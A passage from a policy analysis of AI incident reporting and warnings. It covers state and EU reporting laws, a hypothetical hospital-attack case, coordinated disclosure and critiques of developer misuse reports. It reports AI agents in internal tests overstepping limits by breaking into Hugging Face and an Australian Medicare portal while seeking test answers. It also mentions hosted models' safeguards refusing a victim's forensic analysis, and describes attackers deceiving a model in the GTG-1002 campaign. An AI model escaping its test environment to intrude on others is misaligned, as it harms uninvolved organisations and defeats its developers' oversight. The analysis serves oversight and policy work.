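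California did not require a report for one large incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the law's definition of a reportable incident excludes nearly everything, a company can comply fully without ever filing a report.

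California has started to revisit its rules. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), issued in September, cites AI agents that defeated security controls and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. In November, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

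The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, as Mission Local noted. OpenAI called on Congress that month to set mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The Trump administration also wants federal legislation in place of differing state laws. California and New York can already accept a federal reporting standard as an alternative to their own, though California requires it to be at least substantially equivalent. If both did, a company could follow one set of rules.

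### Do the laws miss too much?

Arnold and Llerena found it doubtful that any of the three state laws required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, even though it was an unexpected attack on an uninvolved company. Nobody had suffered physical injury, so only the deception category could apply. Public information didn't establish whether the models had deceived OpenAI or whether the event showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law shouldn't require a company to establish such facts before it has to report, because a report is supposed to produce them.

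Their argument is even stronger for attacks by users. A government would learn of 50 deaths without a confidential report, but it is much less likely to know about a foiled plot in which a model gave useful answers, and that is when a warning could still prevent harm elsewhere.

They propose basing the duty to report on what the government would learn from a report. Unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and safeguard failures would all qualify, whether or not anyone was hurt. Regulators would get the power to refine these categories, demand details and investigate. To limit the burden on them, companies could send a simple notice first and a full report after dealing with the emergency. They could report less urgent events periodically, sometimes in anonymised and aggregated form. States would share what they learned with the federal government and close allies.

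*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, is more favourable to SB 53 as a first step. But it too concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

One reason to keep the triggers narrow is cost. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules would burden smaller developers and could protect established ones from competition. This is a serious objection to compulsory monitoring, which needs staff and computing power, but a weaker one to a four-item notice about a case the developer has already investigated.

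Regulators could also receive more reports than they can read. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. If developers had to report every flag, a single large service might send 100,000 mistaken reports a year, as in the base-rate example. Developers refer far fewer cases to police. Requiring a notice for each referral would have produced about 15 notices a week from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, which a small office could handle.

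Early reports are often wrong. Even Anthropic's announcement of the GTG-1002 campaign needed a correction. A regulator that acted on an early report might warn the wrong companies. SB 53 lets developers amend a report but doesn't require them to, so early notices would work better if developers had to update them, as under the EU's code.

The most difficult objection to such a duty is that it can discourage a company from looking for misuse, as a duty to report users to the police can. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in risk assessments and suggest minimum requirements so that companies can't avoid a report by skipping the assessment. For attempted attacks, lawmakers could tie the duty to an event that leaves a dated record, such as a referral to the police. Some companies might then make fewer referrals, so the notice to the regulator should be confidential and shouldn't count as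 an admission of fault.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a broader case for the state laws' approach, arguing that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. But this reasoning supports better reporting as much as light regulation, because legislators learn very little from mandated transparency if almost no incident qualifies for a report.

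On balance, the current reporting triggers are too narrow for attempted attacks. A reasonable law would require a developer to send the regulator a short notice within 72 hours of referring a user to the police over a credible threat to life, or of confirming that its model materially helped an intrusion. The developer would describe what kind of attack the user planned, what the model supplied and which safeguards failed, without naming the user or quoting the chats. Developers could report less serious cases as a quarterly count.

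### The example case with and without a death

Suppose the developer in the example case is a large frontier developer, that its model counts as having systemic risk in the EU, that it has signed the code of practice, and that all the state laws are in force.

In the first version, German police reach the user on the night of day 0. The user never got into the hospital's network, and nobody is hurt.

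In the second version, the user is not at home. On day 3 someone breaks into the hospital's network, a system that patients depend on fails, and one patient dies. The RCMP tells the developer the same day. Nobody has yet shown that the intruder used the model's answers, but the developer has a record of its user asking about that hospital and those systems. The connection is reasonably likely, so the reporting periods under the EU's code start on day 3.

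| Law | No harm | One patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No report | Probably no report |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No report | Initial report by day 13 for the death; by day 8 for a serious cyberattack; by day 5 if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| GDPR, Article 33 | No report | No report by the developer, unless someone also obtained personal data it held |
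| NIS2 | No report | No report; the hospital is outside the EU and the developer's own systems are intact |
| CIRCIA, if in force | No report | No report; the developer didn't suffer the intrusion |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Prompt report to police, if the article covers chatbots; made on day 0 | The same, plus any new information |

In the first version, no regulator learns that a model answered questions from someone who seemed to be planning to kill hospital patients. Police in three countries know, but their job is to deal with the user, and they may not tell anyone who oversees AI developers that a safeguard failed.

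The patient's death changes the result in Europe but probably not in California, where the threshold is more than 50 deaths. Even 60 deaths might not be enough, because a person directed the attack and the model only answered questions. If the business customer's logs showed that the second account had set the model to attack the hospital and left it unsupervised, more than 50 deaths would probably make the event a critical safety incident.

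The developer should file the European report even though the patient died in Canada, because Article 55 doesn't expressly limit serious incidents to harm inside the EU and the user reached the model from Germany. On day 3 the developer can't know whether the disruption is irreversible, so it should work to the earliest deadline, day 5. The hospital will probably have separate duties under Canadian privacy law if the intruder saw patients' records.

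The lead records the legal test in the case file on day 1, with a reason for each "no", and repeats the test on day 3. After the death, the lead also sends California a voluntary notice through the portal, explaining why the event probably falls outside SB 53. The notice takes perhaps an hour to write because most of it is already in the European report.

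## Warning the targets and other AI developers

In the example case, the developer needs to warn the Canadian hospital on day 0, though the notices to regulators can wait a few days. The suspended user still has the model's answers and may already have a way into the hospital's network. An intruder as fast as the ShinyHunters attackers could finish the attack before the hospital received a warning sent the next morning.

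Other AI developers also need to be warned quickly. A user whom one company suspends can open an account with another within five minutes, and the second company will see an ordinary new customer unless it has been warned.

A developer shouldn't wait for proof that an attack has succeeded before warning the target, because the target's logs may be the only way to find out. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic notified organisations while it was still investigating.

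Warnings can also do harm. A hospital that disconnects its network after a warning may have to divert ambulances and delay tests, which could hurt patients who were never in danger. The developer should therefore say plainly how sure it is.

### What the target needs to know

The developer should tell the hospital what the user was trying to do, which systems they asked about, and when they sent the first and latest relevant messages. The hospital needs the dates to decide how far back to search. If the user first asked about the network 50 days ago, a search of last week's logs could miss the break-in.

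Indicators help the hospital look for a particular intruder. The most useful are usually the internet addresses the user connected to the model from, with exact times. If one of those addresses also appears in the hospital's remote-access logs, the user has done more than ask the model questions. Finding no match proves little, because attackers often use a different connection for the attack.

The hospital also needs to know what the model refused and what it answered, since a user with a working method poses a different threat from one with general advice. It doesn't need the conversations themselves, which would expose the user's private life and could help another attacker. It needs a named person at the developer who answers the phone at night, because most of its questions will come after it has searched its own logs.

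When the target is a person, the police should usually deliver the warning, because they can judge whether the person is safe at home and offer protection. In the Brazilian case, a message to the family might have reached the father. A developer should contact a person directly only if the danger is imminent and the police can't be reached or won't act. In the Tarasoff case, the campus police knew of the threat, but nobody warned the victim.

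US law complicates a direct warning. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception doesn't let the developer give the user's messages to a private hospital, and it probably doesn't allow a summary either. The developer would need another ground, such as consent that the user gave in the terms of service. It can avoid the problem by asking the police to pass the warning on, but this causes some delay. Where lives may be at stake, the developer should both warn the target directly and ask the police to do so. It should settle the legal grounds for a direct warning with its lawyers well before an incident.

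### Reaching a target that may not believe it

A call from an unfamiliar company about an imminent attack sounds like a scam to a hospital switchboard operator. Criminals make such calls to get staff to open a file or reveal a password. The developer's caller should therefore not ask staff to do either, and should not send links. The caller should give a case number and invite the hospital to call back on the number on the developer's public website. That only works if the website lists a phone number and the person who answers can find the case.

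It helps if someone the hospital already trusts can vouch for the warning. In Canada, that could be the RCMP or the government's Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Many organisations also publish a security contact on their websites in a file called security.txt, but the address may belong to a bug-report mailbox that nobody checks at night.

The developer should count a warning as delivered only when someone who can act on it has acknowledged it. If that hasn't happened within 30 minutes, the caller should try the duty manager, then the chief executive's office, then the local police.

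### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models were looking for the test's answers, and no malicious user was involved. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. Each company knew only part of what had happened, and they took days to put the facts together.

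Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intruder that had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company had logged more than 17,000 events, and the pattern of activity pointed to a swarm of AI agents. A command looks much the same to the victim whichever model wrote it, so Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody can download. It reported the intrusion to the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

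According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI gave a fuller chronology in its technical report, published on 26 August alongside reports by two independent research firms. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. On 17 July, after reading the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.

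Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. During its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. From these matches, both companies concluded that they were probably looking at one intrusion. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

The two companies had therefore been in contact for three days before either realised that they were investigating the same event. Cameron reports in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said the company suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated. If Hugging Face had sent a short list of indicators to the few companies that fitted that description, it might have identified the source on 17 July. OpenAI could also have searched its records as soon as it read that an unknown model had attacked someone. Every developer that reads such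 a notice should search its records, including those of its internal tests.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. After an alert about the tests on 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. Responders found more serious signs on 5 July, but the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew of it. OpenAI's own dates are consistent with this account.

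The uncertainty made Hugging Face's response harder. As Cameron points out, a victim's decisions about police, insurers and customers partly depend on who attacked it, and it may have to make them before it knows. Its legal duties to report a breach apply whoever the attacker was, as HSF Kramer notes. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, wrote for SANS, a security training organisation, that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. Its responders could not tell whether code was left over from the test or was a real tool for hiding an intruder. If OpenAI had identified the leftover code at the start, some of the rebuilding might have been unnecessary.

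Commercial AI models also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first gave the intruder's commands to leading hosted models to reconstruct the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left Hugging Face's systems.

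Developers can't lift their safeguards for everyone who claims to be a victim, because attackers would make the same claim. But a developer that is warning a target already knows who the victim is, so it can offer access for forensic work in the same call. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users, but by then Hugging Face had found another model.

### The Medicare portal

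OpenAI (2026) found that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face intrusion, and it began notifying the owners. It then searched older records for similar events, and the events it found included one in Australia.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. This too happened in an internal run with no malicious user, after OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

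The warning was fairly good. OpenAI explained what the model had been able to read and do on the server, reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it emailed the warning at 2:42 am Canberra time to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news took nine days in all to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. The agency has a security centre that works around the clock, so a phone call would probably have saved at least the first day and a half.

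| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models got in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the target | 20 July | 10 September |
| Delay once OpenAI knew | None | At least 29 days |
| How the target first learned of it | From its own monitoring, before 16 July | From OpenAI's email, on 11 September |

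Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it delayed because it wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agency was also slow, and did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. It set up a local taskforce and named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.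 The government now plans to make reporting of AI breaches compulsory, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

OpenAI told ITPro that it orders its review of past incidents by the type and severity of their effect on others (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). That is a sensible way to schedule investigations, but a first notice takes an hour to write and needn't wait for the review. OpenAI has also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, as Fortune (2026) reported after OpenAI's agents had attacked a German wiki. But there is a well-established custom for disclosing software flaws, and OpenAI followed it when it told the software company JFrog about a flaw on 6 July, a day after its responders had started investigating. If OpenAI had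 treated Services Australia the same way, the agency would have heard in August.

### How developers can warn one another

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. An agreement like this gives a developer a contact at each member company before an emergency. It doesn't cover companies that haven't joined, and a banned user can switch to one of them.

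Developers share some information by publishing it. Anthropic passed intelligence from its 2026 misuse cases to authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate, and published the cases partly to help other developers recognise similar patterns. Its September report covers activity going back to December 2025. Reviewers can learn what to look for from a report published months after the activity, but it comes far too late to stop a particular user.

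Cybersecurity teams have faster channels. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which members warn one another. Health-ISAC serves hospitals and health companies, and the Cyber Threat Alliance plays a similar role for security firms. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, says that one Alliance member, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators a week and receives other members' indicators and unpublished research in return. These channels work well for sharing malicious files and server addresses, but poorly for warning about someone planning a shooting, when the only indicators may be a name and an email address.

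The sender of a warning should mark how widely recipients may share it. Most security teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The named recipients only | The time of a planned police search |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Indicators for one suspected attacker |
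| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need it | A warning for a security firm to pass to the hospitals it protects |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | A new pattern of misuse |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A published report |

Australia's Department of Home Affairs, for example, put TLP:CLEAR on *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident*, its report on a breach that exposed the data of about 12.9 million people. TLP labels are a convention and aren't legally binding, so a recipient that ignores one mainly risks getting no more warnings.

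In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share cyber threat indicators for security purposes even where another law would forbid it, and protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they follow its rules. Before sharing, they must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. Congress wrote the Act to expire on 30 September 2025, so a lawyer has to check that an extension covers the day of the warning. The Act would not cover a warning about a planned shooting or poisoning. It also excludes foreign governments and their components, which might include a publicly funded hospital in Canada.

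### When several models share a weakness

If a user got a model to aid an attack, they may have found a weakness that other companies' models share. Security researchers handle the same problem in software through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The shorter period is the better guide after an attempted attack, because somebody has already used the weakness.

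A model is harder to fix than ordinary software. The developer can often adjust a filter within hours, but retraining takes longer and may only make the failure rarer. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so a published method could keep working on those copies for years. Developers should therefore share exact test cases only among named safety staff and publish at most the general type of weakness.

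The developer that finds the weakness should tell every company it thinks is affected, all on the same day. If it tells one rival first, that rival's hurried fix may reveal the weakness while users of the other models can still exploit it. The developer often can't check which models are affected, because sending dangerous requests to a competitor's service may break that service's rules, but it can send each company the test cases to run. A neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long coordinated disclosures involving many software makers, could manage the timetable.

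### What limits sharing

Privacy law restricts what a developer can tell competitors more than what it can tell police. Under the GDPR, the developer's legitimate interests would probably justify sending competitors a few indicators about the German user when there is a credible danger to life, but hardly a permanent list of suspicious people. Article 10 also restricts who may keep records of criminal offences.

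A developer can reduce the intrusion on a user's privacy by sending other companies a hash of the user's email address instead of the address itself. Each company hashes its own customers' addresses in the same way and learns whose address was sent only if one matches. The hash is still personal data, because anyone who guesses the address can confirm it. Hashing protects payment card numbers much less, because a computer can hash every likely number until it finds the right one.

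The risk under competition law comes mostly from how rival developers respond to a warning. US antitrust agencies stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. But companies that agree among themselves to refuse a customer could be organising an illegal boycott, so each developer should decide independently what to do if a warning matches one of its customers.

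Police may want the developer to keep quiet. If one hospital employee messages a friend about the warning, the news could reach the user before officers do. In some cases, a US court can also forbid a company from revealing that it has received a warrant. The lead should ask the police before warning anyone, and should not mention any planned search in the warning. If the police don't answer and lives may be in danger, the lead should send the warning anyway.

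The hardest harm to repair comes from bans that other companies copy, because one company's mistake can then get an innocent person banned everywhere. In the base-rate example, the 1,000 innocent people reported each year at the middle threshold could lose tools they need for work or study, without learning why, if every large developer banned them. British banks have long shared suspicions of fraud through a database called Cifas, where a fraud marker against a person can last six years, and people with mistaken markers have struggled to open bank accounts.

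A company that receives a warning from another developer should therefore review what the user has done on its own service, and never ban the user automatically. If it does ban the user, it should hear the appeal itself. The warning should also have an expiry date, and the sender should keep a list of recipients so that it can send them a correction if the warning was wrong.

### The two warnings in the example case

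On the 12:05 call to the RCMP, the developer's colleague also asks whether officers object to a warning that omits the user's name and the possible visit in Germany. The officers don't object. At 12:15 the colleague rings the hospital's main number, asks for the head of IT security and gives the case number. The hospital calls back through the developer's website, checks the case with the RCMP and has the written warning by 12:40. Safety teams at other large developers get their warning at 13:00, through contacts agreed in advance.

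| Field | To the hospital | To other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Case number, and a lead who answers at any hour | The same |
| Threat | "Someone has asked our model how to break into your network and has written about wanting people there to die." | "A user has sought help with breaking into a hospital's network. We believe there is a credible danger to life." |
| Dates | "The questions began 50 days ago. We suspended the account today." | The same |
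| Systems | Every system the user asked about, starting with those that patients' lives depend on | Left out |
| What the model supplied | The topics it answered and those it refused, without the text | The type of weakness; test cases go separately to named safety staff |
| Indicators | Internet addresses the user connected from, with times in UTC | The same, plus a hash of the user's email address |
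| Certainty | "We know of no break-in. We have not confirmed who the user is." | The same, plus "There may be an innocent explanation." |
| Request | "Search your logs for the past 50 days and keep them. Check that wards can work if these systems fail. We do not advise disconnecting the network on this warning alone." | "Search for these indicators. Have a person review any match. Do not ban anyone on this warning alone." |
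| Forensic help | Access to a model that will analyse attack data | Not needed |
| Name, conversations, the relative's death | Left out; the police have them | Left out |
| Label | TLP:AMBER+STRICT, plus the hospital's security contractor and the police | TLP:AMBER+STRICT; delete after 30 days unless renewed |

Leaving out the hospital's name makes the second warning less effective. With the name, another developer could search for conversations about that hospital and might find the user even under a new email address. But the search would also return conversations from patients and staff who had asked about the hospital for ordinary reasons. The lead decides to withhold the name while the German police are on their way to a known address, and to send it if they find nobody at home.

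If another developer finds a match, it reports it to the police itself and doesn't send the user's conversations to the lead. If the police have cleared the user by day 30, the lead withdraws both warnings and asks every recipient to confirm that it has deleted the indicators and lifted any restriction based on them.

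## What to tell the public, and when

By 13:00 on day 0, the hospital and the other developers have their warnings and can act on them. Most members of the public can't act on the information, but a public statement lets defenders whom nobody thought to warn check their own systems, and lets outsiders judge how the developer behaved. It can also alert an accomplice, or ruin the life of someone who really was writing a novel. Legally required reports go to officials, so the developer mostly decides when to tell the public.

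### Choosing the moment

| When | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| At once | People can protect themselves while the attack is still possible | Early facts are often wrong, and the suspect can read them |
| After containment | Defenders learn of a method while attackers still use it, and the developer has had time to check | Police may still be looking for people or evidence |
| After an arrest or charge | Police have the suspect's devices, and a court will test the allegations | It can take years or never happen |
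| Only in aggregate | Nobody can identify an individual user | Nobody can check an individual case either |

The public should be told immediately when people have to act to stay safe, for instance if a user has written about poisoning food that is already in the shops. The police or a health agency should normally make the announcement, because people will ask what to do and a software company can't tell them.

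Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case on 13 November 2025, after the campaign had been contained and about seven weeks after investigators had finished mapping it. If Anthropic is right that the attackers worked for the Chinese state, waiting for criminal charges would probably have meant never publishing.

Waiting to go public makes more sense when the suspect is one person who has threatened violence. The police made the Florida and Brazilian cases public, and by then the developer only needed to confirm its part. If officers find no danger, the developer has little reason to publish the case, except to include it in a count of such cases.

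A developer may get reasonable requests to delay disclosure from police who haven't yet secured the evidence, a target that is still fixing a hole in its network, or another developer whose model shares the weakness. A court may be able to order a delay. US securities rules offer an example of how to handle such requests. A listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the attorney general can postpone this, at first for up to 30 days, if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. The rule covers a company's own systems, so it would rarely apply to misuse of a model. But a developer could similarly require an end date and a written reason for any delay, and not accept commercial reasons such as an upcoming product launch.

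### What to withhold

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI's chatbot will no longer reconstruct a past mass attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them, even when the details are available elsewhere. The same limit would suit a developer's publications about its own cases, because publishing such details would give readers information that its model refuses to provide.

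Deciding what to publish is harder for network attacks, because defenders need to know what to look for. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. The snippets make the report's claims more believable and help reviewers at other companies recognise the pattern. But a prompt that still works belongs with the test cases that developers share only among named safety staff.

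Anthropic handled identities unevenly in that report. In the biology section, it withheld the scientists' institutions and countries, saying that identifying the scientists could put them in danger. It also said it was withholding the specific biological agents, yet the case studies name chikungunya and avian influenza, which helps readers who know the field narrow down who the scientists might be. Elsewhere, the report describes two Chinese undergraduates in an alleged espionage group by their city and their school within the university. It also gives one student's past internship and a company where the student was applying for work. A classmate could probably identify that student, and the report mentions no charge against either of them. Defenders can search their records for an attacker's online handle, but they have no use for details of a student's internship.

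A possible trial is another reason to withhold material. In England, a publication that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to active proceedings can be contempt of court, whatever the publisher intended. Other countries are less strict, but a headline quoting a suspect's worst sentence can still reach witnesses and jurors before they see the rest of the conversation. The developer should therefore publish no extracts while a prosecution is possible, not even refusals that make its model look good. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, a judge decided which conversations the public would see, which is fairer than letting either side choose.

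### The objections to the GTG-1002 report

The public report has to keep enough detail for outsiders to check the developer's account. That includes the dates, what the model did and what it refused, how the developer found the case, which safeguards failed, how sure the developer is about who was responsible, and indicators of the attack. Defenders use the dates and indicators, as they would in a private warning. Outsiders can use the rest to tell whether the developer's safeguards worked or the attacker just made a mistake.

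Security researchers criticised Anthropic's 13-page report on GTG-1002 because it contained no indicators of compromise. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing tools already detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who said such reports normally include domain names, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and advice for defenders. djnn also asked how a response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent in its network. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

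Other critics, covered in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), wanted evidence that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to intervene. The report gives a little of this information. In one illustrative example, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving work that took Claude one to four hours. But Anthropic didn't publish the measurements behind the 80 to 90 percent figure.

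Anthropic also applied the 80 to 90 percent figure to "tactical" work in the full report, but to the whole campaign in the shorter announcement, which far more people probably read. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software framework around the model, and that people did this. He estimated that without the model, the job would have taken a team of about ten. That claim is striking in itself and easier to defend than the one in the announcement.

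Anthropic added a dated correction to its announcement, fixing Claude's peak speed, which had been wrong by a wide margin, but did not change the wording about the campaign. Firstpost, an Indian news site, repeated the wrong speed, telling readers that Claude could perform thousands of actions per second. A developer that corrects a number should tell the journalists who used the wrong one, since few of them will look at the page again.

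Anthropic had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it didn't explain why. SC Media pointed out that no government agency had publicly corroborated this. Klein later gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. He said the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and their targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. They also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence because anyone can imitate them, but the overlaps could be strong evidence if outsiders could see them. Klein said that some of the evidence had to stay secret, but Anthropic could have included the working hours in its report.

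Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested that they might have wanted attention. That is possible, but their choice of model is a poor reason to doubt that they worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic has since reported several other users in China who went to some trouble to get access to Claude, presumably because they thought it was better than what they had.

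### Was the restraint justified?

Klein said Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to publish them. There are good reasons for this. Attackers can learn from a published list which of their servers defenders have found, and an address on it may belong to a victim whose machine they took over. Indicators also go out of date faster than they used to. One espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

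Private sharing misses organisations without an agreement, which include most hospitals and small government agencies. Secrecy is not the usual practice either. The security firm Volexity published a report on the China-linked group UTA0388, including indicators, a month before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) linked accounts the company had banned to that group and to another tracked by the firm Proofpoint. At least one email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Readers could compare OpenAI's findings with work by people who had no stake in ChatGPT.

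Anthropic was probably right to keep its indicators private in September 2025, while it was still notifying victims. By November it had banned the accounts, and the attackers knew that. It could then have published the servers and tools the attackers had abandoned, with dates, and withheld anything that identified a victim.

### How the 2026 reports compare

Anthropic's September 2026 report meets many of the objections. It includes indicators for several of the cyber cases, such as internet addresses, domains and Telegram groups. It also gives more space to the safeguards' failures. Anthropic describes a weapons cell in Yemen whose requests its safeguards blocked often but not always. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the purpose was harder to see.

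The attributions are also more careful. Anthropic says one group's identity is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, and cites a July Microsoft report on one of the methods involved. In a case about anti-torpedo weapons, it says it can't attribute the work to a specific entity.

OpenAI's reports follow a fixed pattern, which makes cases easy to compare. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) divides its account of each scam into sections on the actor, the behaviour and the impact. OpenAI is frank about the limits of its evidence. One group of scammers seemed to be making thousands of dollars a day, but that estimate came from their own messages and OpenAI couldn't verify it. The report also names the fake dating services, so a worried customer can find them with a web search.

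According to OpenAI's February report, ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the same user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model. If OpenAI had published only the refusal, readers would have thought that its safeguards had stopped the campaign.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) covers a single case. It names the supposed think tank that the accounts promoted, explains that the investigation began with AI-generated social media posts, and acknowledges that the audience was apparently small.

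| | Anthropic, November 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, February and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Approximate detection date, length of investigation | Overall period; a month or season for some cases | No ban dates in the two scam cases |
| What the model did | Stage by stage | Case by case | Case by case, with redacted screenshots |
| What it refused | No figures | Described in some cases, once with a ratio | Described for the Japanese campaign |
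| How the developer found it | Sustained activity set off detection | A tip, a classifier or an internal investigation | Explained in August, but not for the two scams |
| What failed | The attackers deceived the model; no account of how long this went unnoticed | Partial blocks, and users who returned after bans | Not explained for the two scams |
| Attribution | "High confidence", without grounds | Varies by case | "Likely" or "very likely", often with grounds |
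| Indicators | None | Technical traces for several cases | Names of fake services and a front organisation |

None of these reports can show how common misuse is. Anthropic chose its "most notable and novel" cases and warns that they aren't typical. Its analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse is broader, but it covers only cyberattacks and only people the company caught.

### OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report

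OpenAI may partly fill this gap for violence. On 30 October 2026 it promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo reports that it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and similar problems, and that it will include anonymised examples, new safeguards, policy changes and "relevant data to support these findings".

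OpenAI hasn't said what data the report will include. As Rijo points out, it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of banned accounts or automatically ended ChatGPT chats, or the error rate of its age-estimation system. It has promised "meaningful findings" but will decide for itself which findings are meaningful. The report's title is also unsettled, since the announcement's first paragraph calls it a Community Safeguards Report.

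The following counts would let outsiders follow cases from the first flag to the result:

| Count | Breakdown | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Users and conversations | Consumer and business services | Shows whether a rise in flags only reflects growth |
| Flags | Type of harm | Shows what the software is looking for |
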